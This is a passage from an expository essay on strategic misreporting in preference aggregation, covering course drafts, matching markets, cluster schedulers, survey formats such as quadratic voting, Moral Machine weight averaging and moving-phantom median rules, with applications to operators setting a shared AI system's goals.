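The published paper, *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2012), instead proposes a new draft procedure in which students submit honest lists and a computer makes the strategic adjustments for them. The computer draws the random order, works out when each course will fill up, and rearranges each list to get that student the best ten courses they can get. Rearranging the lists changes when courses fill up, so the computer repeats the calculation until the times stop changing. In a large class, no student can then do better by misreporting. The evenly spaced phantoms described earlier similarly turn honest reports into the outcome that strategic reports would have produced under the mean rule.

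In simulations with the Harvard data, the new draft did better than the one Harvard actually ran, but not as well as that older draft would have done with honest lists. The new draft still moves students towards crowded courses, but it takes the random order into account, so these gambles don't fail. Quest University in Canada introduced a draft with a similar computer proxy in August 2013.

The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School was the first to use a course allocation system that gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for prices at which demand roughly matches the available seats. The system is strategyproof in the limit of a very large market, meaning that students there can't gain by misreporting their preferences. *Further progress on course allocation, by Budish, Gao, Othman, Rubinstein and Zhang* (2023), a blog post on later work, reports that the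 system is not strategyproof in samples of realistic size, although the researchers had trouble finding misreports that helped a student.

The Harvard draft resembles a shared AI system in that the students had a real stake in the result, reported to a program that served all of them, and could see which requests were popular. The main difference is that each student received a separate set of courses, whereas operators usually share one decision. This probably reverses the misreporting. Students move a popular course up because others will take the seats. An operator who expects colleagues to push for a goal can move it down, since their reports will already secure it, and put more weight on something those colleagues neglect. The draft is a closer comparison if operators compete for the system's time to get their own tasks done.

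### Misreporting where honesty is the best policy

Many markets for jobs and university places use deferred acceptance, a procedure designed to let applicants safely report their true preferences. Each applicant first applies to the programme at the top of their list. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to the next programme on their lists, which may drop someone it was keeping to make room for them. The process ends when there are no more applications to make. An applicant loses nothing by listing an unlikely programme first, because after a rejection the next programme considers them exactly as if they had applied there at the start.

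The residency match, which places American medical graduates in hospital training posts, uses a version of this procedure. Rees-Jones (2018), in *Suboptimal behavior in strategy-proof mechanisms*, found that some students still made futile attempts to game it. This evidence is weaker than the Harvard comparison because it comes from a survey in which students described their own lists. Some students won't admit to misreporting, and others may misunderstand the question. For instance, a student who ranks a prestigious hospital low because her partner can't move there has reported her true priorities, but may think she hasn't.

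An experiment with assigned rewards avoids this problem. In an online task similar to the real match, with money at stake, 23 per cent of 1,714 medical students misrepresented their preferences. They had just been through the real match, so they were almost certainly familiar with the procedure.

In *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer identified misreports in real rankings without asking applicants about their preferences. Israeli graduate programmes in psychology offer places on the same course with and without funding, and applicants rank these separately. Nearly everyone would prefer the funded place, so an applicant who ranks the unfunded one higher has almost certainly misreported.

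*The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* (2021) reports that applicants in an Israeli admissions match often turned down scholarship money in their rankings. They had no obvious reason to do so, since a scholarship is also a sign of ability. Some may have thought that asking for funding would reduce their chances of admission, which would be a sensible worry in many other admissions systems. Israel had only recently introduced deferred acceptance in this market, and the previous process had left plenty of room for strategy.

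The method gives a lower limit on misreporting, because it can't detect an applicant who puts a safe programme above a favourite one. The lists alone don't show which programme is the favourite. Surveys of the applicants suggest that such misreports are also common. The surveys probably understate the problem, because fewer people admitted to the funding misreport than had made it.

Weaker applicants misreported more, but they were also less likely to win funding, so many of them probably lost nothing by misreporting. False reports were similarly common in the laboratory among voters who had little chance of affecting the median. In a real market, though, an applicant does occasionally give up a scholarship by misreporting.

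The analogy to operators ranking an AI system's goals is weaker here than at Harvard, because an applicant wants a single place and the programmes have preferences of their own. But the finding about behaviour probably carries over. If medical students misreport to a procedure that determines where they will spend years of their careers, a company can't assume its departments will report honestly just because it has adopted a strategyproof rule.

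### Making honesty obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers an explanation for such mistakes. A strategy is obviously dominant if, whenever someone has to choose between it and an alternative, its worst possible result from that point is at least as good as the alternative's best. A procedure is obviously strategyproof if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone. People can then see that honesty is best without working out what the others might do.

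Deferred acceptance fails the test because the worst result of an honest list can be worse than the best result of a false one. Suppose an applicant prefers programme A to programme B. If she lists A first, she may get neither. If she lists B first, she may still get A, because B may reject her and A then accept her. To see why honesty is better, she has to consider the cases one by one. If A would accept her, the honest list guarantees her a place there, whereas the false one may leave her at B. If A would reject her, B will treat her the same whichever list she submits. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) showed that this is a general problem with procedures that produce stable matches, meaning matches in which no applicant and programme would both rather have each other.

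The median rule fails too. An operator who honestly reports 70 may get a median of 10, whereas one who reports 100 may get a median of exactly 70. This could explain many of the false reports in laboratory tests of the median rule.

Random serial dictatorship passes the test if people choose in person. A student who sees the remaining courses when their turn comes can do no better than to take the ten they like best. In Li's experiments, participants made fewer mistakes when they chose this way than when they submitted lists to the same rule. However, this rule also gave the Harvard students the worst results.

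An organisation that used random dictatorship for a shared AI system could tell the chosen operator about the draw before asking what the system should do, which would make it just as obvious that honesty is the best strategy. But the organisation would then learn only that operator's priorities.

### Disguised jobs on computing clusters

Users of a computing cluster, a large group of shared machines, submit jobs, and a program called a scheduler decides which jobs get which machines. This case is the closest to the technical side of the problem. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes two cases of users who gamed such a scheduler.

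In two reported cases, users gamed the rules for allocating computing resources. The first was at Yahoo, on a cluster running Hadoop, software that splits large computations into a map phase, which processes pieces of the data, and a reduce phase, which combines the results. The cluster had separate slots for each phase. A user noticed that the map slots were in heavy demand and rewrote his jobs as long reduce phases that also did the mapping. In the second case, a large search company gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. Users soon added infinite loops to their code so that the machines looked busy even when doing nothing useful. These are anecdotes and don't show how many users behaved this way.

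Ghodsi and colleagues propose a rule that equalises each user's share of whichever resource that user needs most. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of Bob's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The rule runs three tasks for Ann and two for Bob, which gives Ann two thirds of the memory and Bob two thirds of the processors. If Ann claims that each of her tasks needs 6 gigabytes, she reaches two thirds of the memory after two tasks, so the rule runs two of her tasks instead of three. Ghodsi and colleagues prove that the rule is strategyproof when every user needs resources in fixed proportions.

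These users misstated what their jobs needed, but their goal of getting the jobs finished sooner was never in doubt. A scheduler can compare a claimed need with what the job later uses, but no such check is available for an operator's claim that one goal matters twice as much as another. Users still defeated the scheduler's check by using infinite loops to fake the use. If an AI system infers operators' priorities from how they use it, operators could mislead it in the same way by sending requests they don't need.

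## What misreporting does to measured disagreement

A company might also use operators' reports to judge how much the operators disagree before deciding whether one assistant can serve all five of its departments. Strategic reports can make the measured disagreement much too high or, less obviously, too low.

### Distances between reports

When operators report weights, one can compare two of them by adding up the differences on each goal. This is the L1 distance, the same measure that determined participants' payments in the Karlsruhe experiment. If one operator divides 100 points among three goals as (20, 20, 60) and another as (10, 65, 25), the differences are 10, 45 and 35, so the distance is 90. The two reports would match if one operator moved 45 points, since each moved point closes a gap on two goals. The distance is 0 for identical reports and 200 for two operators who give everything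 to different goals. For a whole group, one can take the average over all pairs,

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \sum_{k} |w_{ik} - w_{jk}|,$$

where $n$ is the number of operators and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that operator $i$ gives to goal $k$.

The Kendall distance between two operators' rankings is the number of pairs of goals they put in opposite orders. With three goals, it ranges from 0 to 3. When each report is a single number, another measure of disagreement is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

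Exaggeration affects these measures differently. In the earlier example with two goals, the operators wanted 20, 40, 55, 70 and 80 per cent for goal A but ended up reporting 0, 0, 75, 100 and 100. The average distance between two operators' figures doubled, while the variance rose from 456 to 2,100, because squaring gives extreme reports more weight. The Kendall distances didn't change, since everyone still ranked the two goals in the same order as before. This kind of exaggeration therefore doesn't affect rankings, but rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels.

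### Different groups with identical reports

Two of the four sets of ideals that Puppe and Rollmann gave their participants show how misleading reported weights can be. In one group, the similar group, all five people want project 3 to get between 55 and 70 units out of 100. In the divided group, one person wants most of the money for project 1, another wants most of it for project 2, and the other three want most of it for project 3. The table shows each person's ideal and what they are predicted to report under the mean rule.

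| Predicted report | Ideal in the similar group | Ideal in the divided group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 100) | (10, 20, 70) | (20, 20, 60) |
| (0, 0, 100) | (20, 10, 70) | (10, 8, 82) |
| (0, 0, 100) | (20, 20, 60) | (5, 10, 85) |
| (100, 0, 0) | (30, 15, 55) | (70, 10, 20) |
| (0, 100, 0) | (15, 30, 55) | (10, 65, 25) |
| **Average distance: 140** | **27** | **90.2** |

True disagreement is more than three times as large in the divided group, but both groups submit the same five reports. Three of the ten pairs of reports are identical and the other seven are 200 apart, so the average distance is 140 in both groups. The outcome is also the same, (20, 20, 60), so it can't be used to tell the groups apart either.

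A better formula wouldn't help either. Any formula applied to these reports alone, whether it uses the variance or shrinks every distance to allow for exaggeration, must give both groups the same answer, so it can't recover the true disagreement.

Real participants only partly followed this prediction. In the similar group, only about one vote in ten matched it, so actual reports from such a group would probably still contain some information about the true ideals. But an analyst who has only the reports doesn't know how many people exaggerated, and so doesn't know how much to correct for.

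Exaggeration can reverse a comparison between groups. In another of the four sets, the true average distance is 71, lower than in the divided group, but the average distance in the predicted reports is 150, which is higher. In the remaining set, the true average is 90.4, almost the same as in the divided group, and the average in the predicted reports is 160, the highest value possible with five people and three projects.

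When everyone gives everything to a single project, the average disagreement depends only on how many people back each project. For five people and three projects, it can only be 0, 80, 120, 140 or 160. This average reflects how the group splits into camps, but not how far apart the camps' true priorities are.

### False agreement

The table also contains the opposite error. Three people in the divided group report (0, 0, 100), so they appear to agree completely. Yet one of them wants 60 units for project 3 and another wants 85, and their full ideals are 50 apart. The last two people in the similar group have ideals only 30 apart, but their reports are 200 apart. Anyone who used these reports to decide who needed to work out a compromise would pick the wrong people.

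Misreporting exaggerates the differences between camps and hides differences within them. In all four sets the first effect is larger, so measured disagreement rises. In other cases it can fall. Suppose five operators want goal A to get 0, 0, 18, 18 and 100 per cent. In the mean rule's equilibrium they report 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, and the outcome is 20. The average distance between two operators' figures for goal A falls from 43.6 points to 40, because the four at the low end now report the same figure.

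A misreport can also make two opponents look like allies. Under the normalized median rule, the person in the divided group who wants (20, 20, 60) can get exactly that by reporting (10, 60, 30), if the others are honest. Her measured distance from the person who wants (10, 65, 25) then falls from 90 to 10, while her measured distance from the person who wants (10, 8, 82) rises from 44 to 104. The group's average distance rises only from 90.2 to 96.2, so someone who watched only the average could easily miss her apparent change of sides. None of the participants in Karlsruhe found a lie of this kind.

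Rankings have similar problems. In the earlier Borda example, three operators rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, so the Kendall distance between the camps is 1. If the two bury A by reporting B, C, A, the distance rises to 2, because their reports now contain a preference for C over A that nobody holds. If the other three retaliate by reporting A, C, B, the distance rises to 3. The camps then appear to disagree about every pair of options, although all five operators think C is the worst.

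Misreporting can also make people's rankings look more similar than their true preferences are. In the course draft example, a student whose true order was B, A, C, D had a reason to list A first, which made the list identical to a classmate's. Real Harvard students likewise put the two most popular courses first more often in their submitted lists than in their true preferences. Strategy can have this effect when people compete for scarce places, but people who are trying to move a shared decision in different directions tend to overstate their differences.

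### Surveys that steer nothing

One remedy is to ask operators about their priorities in a separate survey that has no effect on the system. They then have no strategic reason to exaggerate, but they also have less reason to answer carefully. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) points out that respondents to ordinary opinion surveys face no consequences for misstating their opinions, or for reporting an opinion on something they have never thought about. Some may also use their answers to show loyalty to a group.

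Political scientists have studied this problem with factual questions, because they can check the answers. American Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts that reflect well or badly on a president, such as whether unemployment rose. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between the parties. They attribute part of the original gap to partisan cheerleading, in which people give an answer they don't really believe because it flatters their side. In their model, respondents weigh the satisfaction of cheering against the reward for being right.

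The effect seems to be smaller across the wider literature. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies. On average, the parties' answers differed by about 19 per cent of the scale, and payments, appeals for honesty and similar treatments reduced this to about 14 per cent. Rholes, Wabitsch and colleagues (2024) studied a less partisan question, future inflation, and found that rewarding accuracy reduced disagreement by a third.

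Researchers disagree about how much of this is insincere, though some of it almost certainly is. Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15 per cent of Republicans chose the obviously smaller crowd, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats. But a payment may also make people think harder and remember facts they would otherwise have ignored, in which case their unpaid answers were biased but sincere. *Expressive Survey Responding* describes the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters as "limited and ambiguous". *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study suggesting that partisans' different views of the economy after the 2024 election may have been sincere.

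These studies concern facts. There is no correct answer for how much a department values speed over accuracy, so a company can't pay its departments for reporting their priorities correctly. Still, the studies show that the measured gap between two groups can depend on what people gain from their answers, even when the survey results don't affect any decision.

A survey also measures disagreement accurately only as long as operators believe nobody will act on the results. If a company uses them to decide which departments get their own assistant, a department that wants one has a reason to exaggerate how much its priorities differ from the others'.

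### Making strong opinions expensive

Cavaillé and colleagues tested quadratic voting, a survey format in which exaggerating a preference on one policy leaves the respondent with fewer votes for the others. Each respondent gets a fixed number of credits to buy votes for or against the policies on a list. One vote on a policy costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and so on. With 100 credits and ten policies, a respondent can cast ten votes on one policy and none on the rest, or three votes on every policy with 10 credits left over.

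The rising price gives people a reason to spread their votes. Suppose a respondent cares about two policies, and each vote is worth 4 points to her on the first and 3 on the second. Eight votes on the first and six on the second cost 64 + 36 = 100 credits and are worth 50 points. Ten votes on the first policy alone would be worth only 40. If $u_k$ is the value of a vote on policy $k$ and $v_k$ is the number of votes, she wants to

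$$\text{maximise } \sum_k u_k v_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k v_k^2 \le 100.$$

If we ignore the need for whole votes, she does best by making $v_k$ proportional to $u_k$, so her votes show how much she cares about each policy relative to the others. If every vote took 1 credit instead, she would do best to spend all her credits on the first policy, much as voters do under the mean rule.

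The calculation assumes that votes have value, but votes in a survey have no effect, so respondents have to treat their credits as if they mattered. To test whether quadratic voting works anyway, Cavaillé and colleagues surveyed 3,551 Americans about ten policies in October 2018. They randomly assigned each person to quadratic voting, a standard scale from strong opposition to strong support, or the same scale plus a question about how important the issue was to them.

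Respondents could then promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. (The researchers later discovered that their funding rules didn't allow these donations, so the winners kept the full amount.) If a survey format measures strength of feeling well, people with more extreme answers should promise more to their side.

Quadratic voting did best on this test. Compared with the standard scale, moving from one end to the other predicted a larger change in donations, by 0.59 standard deviations for gun control and 0.37 for immigration. Adding the importance question improved on the standard scale by only about 0.2 standard deviations on each issue. Four months later, a smaller sample did further tasks, such as writing to senators. Quadratic voting mostly did better again, but the results were more uncertain, and in one analysis it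 had almost no advantage for letters about the minimum wage.

Quadratic voting also revealed differences that the standard scale had hidden. On the standard scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women. With quadratic voting, the more votes people cast for the policy, the larger the share of women among them. Most people probably did support equal pay, but some cared about it more than others.

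Quadratic voting is harder to use, and 6 per cent of those assigned to it dropped out, compared with 1 per cent for the other formats. It isn't clear how much the quadratic rule matters, since people may answer better simply because they have to choose. A budget that is too tight may lead people to cut votes more or less at random. Because everyone gets the same number of credits, someone who cares deeply about every issue can cast the same votes as someone who cares a little about each. The votes also depend on which issues are listed, so two surveys with different lists could produce different disagreement figures for the same people.

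A fixed budget doesn't stop people from misreporting strategically when their answers influence a decision. The participants in Karlsruhe had exactly 100 units to divide and still exaggerated. If quadratic votes decided an AI system's goals, an operator could save credits by understating their support for any goal that colleagues were sure to support.

### Working backwards from strategic reports

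If operators also reported their priorities before they learned how the rule works, an analyst can try to estimate how much strategy has changed their later reports by comparing the two sets, as in the comparison of Harvard's May survey with the July course lists. Operators may have changed their minds in between, but the direction of the change helps to distinguish this from strategy. Suppose an operator reports 70, sees an outcome of 53 and then reports 100. The mean rule rewards that change, whereas an operator persuaded by colleagues would be more likely to move towards 53.

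This comparison probably underestimates misreporting, because some operators misreport from the start, as most participants did under the mean rule in Karlsruhe. An organisation with many operators could instead tell a random half that their answers will steer the system and the other half, truthfully, that theirs won't. A difference in average disagreement between the two halves would be due to the incentive or to chance, though the half whose answers don't count might answer carelessly.

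An analyst who knows the rule can also work out which ideals would lead an operator to make each report. With two goals and the mean rule, an operator who reports 0 wants the outcome or less, one who reports 100 wants the outcome or more, and one who reports anything in between wants exactly the outcome. For the reports 0, 0, 75, 100 and 100, the outcome is 55, so one operator wants 55, two want 55 or less, and two want 55 or more. The average distance between their ideals could be anything from 0 to 60, and in the example it was 30.

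With three goals, an analyst can learn just as little from the reports. The five reports in the table would also be an equilibrium if all five people wanted exactly (20, 20, 60), because none of them could improve on the outcome, or if each person really wanted the extreme they reported. True disagreement could therefore be anything from 0 to at least 140, even if the analyst is certain that everyone played the equilibrium.

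Repeated decisions narrow the range if the outcome varies. An operator who reports 100 when the outcome is 50, and 0 when it is 60, must want something between 50 and 60 if the operator's priorities haven't changed. A designer could vary the outcome by adding fixed ballots to the average, but the operators would then be subject to decisions that the designer had distorted to measure their disagreement.

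These inferences also depend on everyone reporting strategically. If the outcome is 55 and an operator honestly reports 70, the model wrongly implies that the operator wants 55. In Karlsruhe, only a little over a third of the votes under the mean rule matched the prediction exactly, so such errors could be common. To correct for them, an analyst would need to estimate how many operators are honest, and can't do that from the strategic reports alone.

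## Averaging people's ethical weights: the Moral Machine model

A self-driving car whose brakes have failed may have to choose between hitting a wall, which would kill its passengers, and swerving into pedestrians. The Moral Machine, a research website, showed people dilemmas like this and asked which outcome they preferred. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these answers, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could make the choice for the car. The system applies the mean rule to people's ethical weights.

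The model describes each outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them are pregnant women, athletes or dogs. Each person has a vector, a list with one weight for each feature, that turns any outcome into a score. Suppose someone's weights give 1 point for each person spared and 0.2 for each dog. Sparing two people then scores 2, and sparing one person and a dog scores 1.2. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model adds random noise to the scores, and it predicts that this person will spare the two people about 79 per cent of the time. Each person's weights are estimated by finding the ones that make their actual answers most likely.

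Noothigattu and colleagues then average all 1.3 million vectors, and the car chooses the outcome that scores highest under the average. They average in advance because a car in an emergency has only a split second to decide. To test the averaged model, they compared its choices with the winners of a Borda count over the individual models, and the two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with holding a vote every time. But a Borda count between two options is a majority vote, so the test can't show whether minorities have influence in proportion to their numbers.

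Noothigattu and colleagues list poorly informed users, too few answers per person and contentious features among the limitations of their system, but not strategic answers. This omission was reasonable for the data they had. The website was originally built to study how people judge moral dilemmas, and the idea of using the answers to automate decisions came later, so visitors had little reason to exaggerate. Future visitors would have a reason to exaggerate if cars followed the average.

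### Honest reports from two groups

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) models a population split into a majority and a minority, where the minority's share $\alpha$ is below one half. All members of a group have the same true weights. Each group reports a vector of weights, and the system averages the two vectors in proportion to group size.

Every reported vector must have length 1. Feffer (2023), in a research summary also titled *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, explains that this prevents any one person from having undue influence. In the original model, people who answer more consistently have longer vectors. Doubling all the weights in the example above would raise the predicted 79 per cent to about 95. In a plain average, more consistent people would therefore count for more.

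Fixing the length leaves only the direction, so one can picture each report as an arrow on a clock face. The car's choices also depend only on the direction of the average, because doubling every weight doesn't change which outcome scores highest. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, two arrows at an angle $\theta$ (in radians) agree on a fraction

$$\rho = \frac{\pi - \theta}{\pi}$$

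of them. Arrows 60 degrees apart agree on two thirds of all dilemmas, and arrows pointing in opposite directions agree on none. Each group wants as many decisions as possible to go its way, so it wants the average to point as nearly as possible in its own true direction.

Even if both groups are honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases. That share is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups:

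| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputed cases a 40% minority wins | Disputed cases a 30% minority wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% | 4% |

The average divides the straight line between the two arrowheads in proportion to group size, but the outcome of the disputed cases depends on how it divides the angle between the arrows. Equal lengths of the line cover less of the angle near its ends than near its middle, so the 40 per cent of the line nearest the majority's arrowhead covers less than 40 per cent of the angle. The effect is small when the groups nearly agree. When they are almost opposed, their arrows nearly cancel, leaving mostly the majority's surplus.

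### How the majority cancels the minority

If only the minority is strategic, it can do much better. Feffer and colleagues prove that it can pull the average away from the majority's reported direction by at most

$$\arcsin\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

which is about 42 degrees for a minority of 40 per cent and 25 degrees for one of 30 per cent. To get the full pull, the minority must report an arrow at right angles to the resulting average.

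For a minority of 40 per cent, this means reporting a direction 132 degrees from the majority's. If the groups are really 60 degrees apart, this report exaggerates their disagreement and raises the minority's share of the disputed cases from 39 to 70 per cent. If they are really 170 degrees apart, it understates their disagreement but still raises the minority's share from 11 to 25 per cent, because the arrows cancel less.

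Whatever the minority reports, the majority can counter it by leaning its own arrow to the other side until the two sideways pulls cancel. The average then points exactly where the majority wants. This always works because the majority's arrow has more weight. For example, if a minority of 40 per cent pulls at right angles to the majority's true direction, the majority leans 42 degrees the other way. The minority can't always do the same, because it may not have enough weight to cancel the majority's sideways pull.

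The majority therefore wins every disputed case in any pure Nash equilibrium, one in which each group sends a definite report instead of choosing at random. If the average gave any other result, the majority could gain by changing its report.

The ordinary mean rule gives minorities more influence than averaging directions does. Suppose 60 per cent of operators want a goal to get 80 per cent of a system's effort and the other 40 per cent want it to get 20 per cent. If everyone is strategic, the majority reports 100, the minority reports 0, and the outcome is 60. The majority wants a higher outcome but can't report more than 100. Directions have no maximum, so a majority reporting a direction can always exaggerate further.

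The equilibrium reports also contain almost no information about how much the groups disagree, because the angle between the reports depends only on the sizes of the groups. With a minority of 40 per cent, the reports are 132 degrees apart whatever the true angle. Groups that are really 20 degrees apart disagree on 11 per cent of dilemmas, but anyone who took their reports at face value would estimate 73 per cent.

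A pure equilibrium exists only if the true angle between the groups is less than

$$\pi - \arcsin\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

The limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30 per cent, about 138 degrees for one of 40 per cent, and close to 90 degrees when the groups are almost equal in size.

Suppose the minority has 40 per cent and its true direction is 150 degrees clockwise from the majority's. The minority pulls the average clockwise, and the majority shifts its report 42 degrees anticlockwise to cancel the pull. But the shorter way from the majority's new report to the minority's true direction is now anticlockwise, so the minority switches to pulling anticlockwise. This brings the average to 126 degrees from the minority's true direction instead of 150. The majority then shifts its report clockwise, the minority switches back, and the reports never settle.

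### Testing the assumptions

Members of real groups report separately. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that they needn't collude, provided they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Their argument relies on every member wanting what the group wants, but considering individuals leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the average differs from the majority's true direction. Each member of the majority would then pull it sideways as hard as possible, and since they outnumber the minority, the average would move. So no set of individual reports can be a pure equilibrium unless the average matches the majority's true direction.

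People might not find this equilibrium. The majority's members would have to misreport by the right amount in total, and if too many did so, the average would overshoot. Among 1.3 million people, even a slight dislike of lying could outweigh the tiny gain from a false report. A few departments that share an assistant and see the result of each round of reports are much more likely to reach the equilibrium.

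The assumption that each group is uniform limits the result more. Feffer and colleagues say the problems they identify don't simply disappear when members of a group differ, but they prove their theorems only for two uniform groups. The proof no longer works with three camps of equal size, because no camp has enough weight to cancel the other two if both pull in the same direction. People who disagree about age, gender, legality and numbers all at once may not form a stable majority.

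The agreement formula assumes that dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, but real ones are not. If nearly every emergency forced a choice between passengers and pedestrians, two people with similar weights on everything else could still disagree almost every time. The majority can cancel the minority's report whether or not this assumption holds.

The model also lets people report their weights directly. Feffer justifies this by assuming each person can answer any number of questions. Real visitors answered about 14 on average, so they had only rough control over 23 weights. A visitor who wants cars to favour the young can still choose the younger group every time, whatever the numbers on each side, but can't set an arrow to exactly 132 degrees.

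So few answers also make the honest reports less reliable. In simulations with ten features, Noothigattu and colleagues found that weights learned from 30 answers per person led to the right group choice 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for 100 answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview-based study of kidney allocation, found that models of individuals were inaccurate and argues that no way of combining such models can represent the population.

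Noothigattu and colleagues cite 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, as a case with better data. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees helped to decide which organisations should receive donations. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their answers with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. But these conditions also suit strategic answering. Recipients have a stake in where the food goes, each person's answers have a real effect on the result, and 100 questions allow much finer control over the learned weights than 14. Nothing suggests that the participants answered strategically, and Noothigattu and colleagues describe them as exceptionally thoughtful. The charity's system combined the models with a Borda count instead of an average, which Feffer and colleagues note doesn't necessarily prevent strategic voting.

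### Random draws and medians

Feffer and colleagues consider random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn person's preferences decide the outcome. The method is strategyproof, and a minority of 40 per cent would get its way in 40 per cent of disputed cases on average. But Feffer and colleagues report objections from earlier writers that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't drawn. One person's preferences may also be a poor basis for momentous decisions, and people may trust a colleague's judgment but not that of a random member of the public.

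They also consider taking the median of each weight separately. With two uniform groups, this is strategyproof and stable, but the majority wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. In that respect it is worse than the mean, which gives an honest minority some influence.

In more varied groups, the median isn't even safe from misreporting, because only the direction of the result matters. Suppose three people's true weights on two features are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The medians are 0.6 and 0.6, so the car gives both features equal weight. If the first person instead reports roughly (0.45, 0.89), the medians become 0.45 and 0.6, exactly the ratio that person wants. Scaling created the same loophole in the Karlsruhe experiment. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes a related problem for judgments on several connected issues. Median rules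 prevent manipulation on each issue, but also requiring the collective judgments to be consistent with each other leads to an impossibility result.

Feffer and colleagues don't recommend any of these rules as a general solution. They suggest that such systems may also need ways for people to debate and reconcile their values, since better voting rules won't remove the conflict.

### Proportional rules and later work

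Later research has mostly studied the unfairness that remains when everyone is honest. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies what it calls linear social choice, in which each person's ranking comes from a hidden weight vector and the collective ranking must come from one too. It requires, among other things, that the collective ranking match the majority's view on every pair of options whenever some set of weights makes that possible. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), fitting a single best set of weights can violate such requirements, so the 2024 paper adapts a voting rule that meets them. These requirements govern how a rule uses the rankings it receives and do not protect against false ones. Matching the majority on every pair would also not help the minority in Feffer and colleagues' model.

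*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) looks for one fixed set of weights that treats people proportionally over many decisions. With two uniform groups and evenly spread dilemmas, this is easy if everyone reports honestly. If the minority is 40 per cent of the population, the chosen arrow lies 40 per cent of the way round from the majority's arrow to the minority's. But a strategic majority could cancel this shift by reporting weights further from the minority's than its true ones, just as it can under the mean.

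Another approach is to drop fixed weights. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses Moral Machine data to test voting rules that aim to give each group its fair share of a series of decisions. A rule can do this by giving more influence to people who have lost earlier votes, but that creates a new reason to misreport. Someone who expects a favoured option to win anyway can vote against it, appear to have lost, and gain more influence over the next decision.

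## Truthful rules for dividing weight among goals

The median rule works when a group chooses a single number, but with three or more goals the medians may not add up to 100. Scaling them to fit, as in the Karlsruhe experiment, lets operators gain by lying. Freeman and colleagues found a way to make the medians add up without rewarding such lies, as long as operators judge every result by its L1 distance from their ideal.

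### Medians with moving phantoms

Their method uses phantoms, the artificial votes described earlier, but lets them move. With $n$ operators, a computer adds $n + 1$ phantoms to the $n$ reports for each goal, in the same positions for every goal. The phantoms all start at 0 and outnumber the reports, so every median starts at 0 too. The computer then slides the phantoms upwards on a schedule that the designer fixed in advance. Each median rises or stays where it is, and the computer stops when the medians add up to 100. Rules of this kind are called moving-phantom mechanisms, and they differ only in the schedule.

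In the version called Independent Markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced from 0 to the highest phantom. In the earlier example, where three operators want (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), the four phantoms stop at 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 50. Each goal then has seven votes, 0, 0, 16.7, 33.3, 50, 50 and 50, and gets the middle one, 33.3. The table shows what happens if operator 1, who wants (50, 50, 0), reports (100, 0, 0) instead.

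| | Everyone honest | Operator 1 reports (100, 0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phantoms for each goal | 0, 16.7, 33.3, 50 | 0, 20, 40, 60 |
| Reports for goal 1 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 100 |
| Reports for goal 2 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 0, 50 |
| Reports for goal 3 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 |
| Result | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | (40, 20, 40) |
| Distance from operator 1's ideal | 66.7 | 80 |

Goal 1 moves closer to what she wants, but goals 2 and 3 move further away, and she ends up worse off.

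Freeman and colleagues show that the same results come from a voting game. Each operator has one credit per goal and chooses how much of it to spend on that goal. Each goal's share is then its portion of all the credits spent. The only equilibrium outcome of this game is the Independent Markets result. In the example, each operator spends a full credit on each of the two goals they want, so every goal collects two of the six credits. (The rule's name comes from a similar description, in which operators have a separate dollar to spend in each goal's market.)

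With two goals, evenly spaced phantoms reproduce the mean rule's equilibrium. Independent Markets sometimes does the same with three goals. For example, if the members of either the similar or the divided group discussed earlier report honestly, Independent Markets produces (20, 20, 60), the predicted equilibrium under the mean rule.

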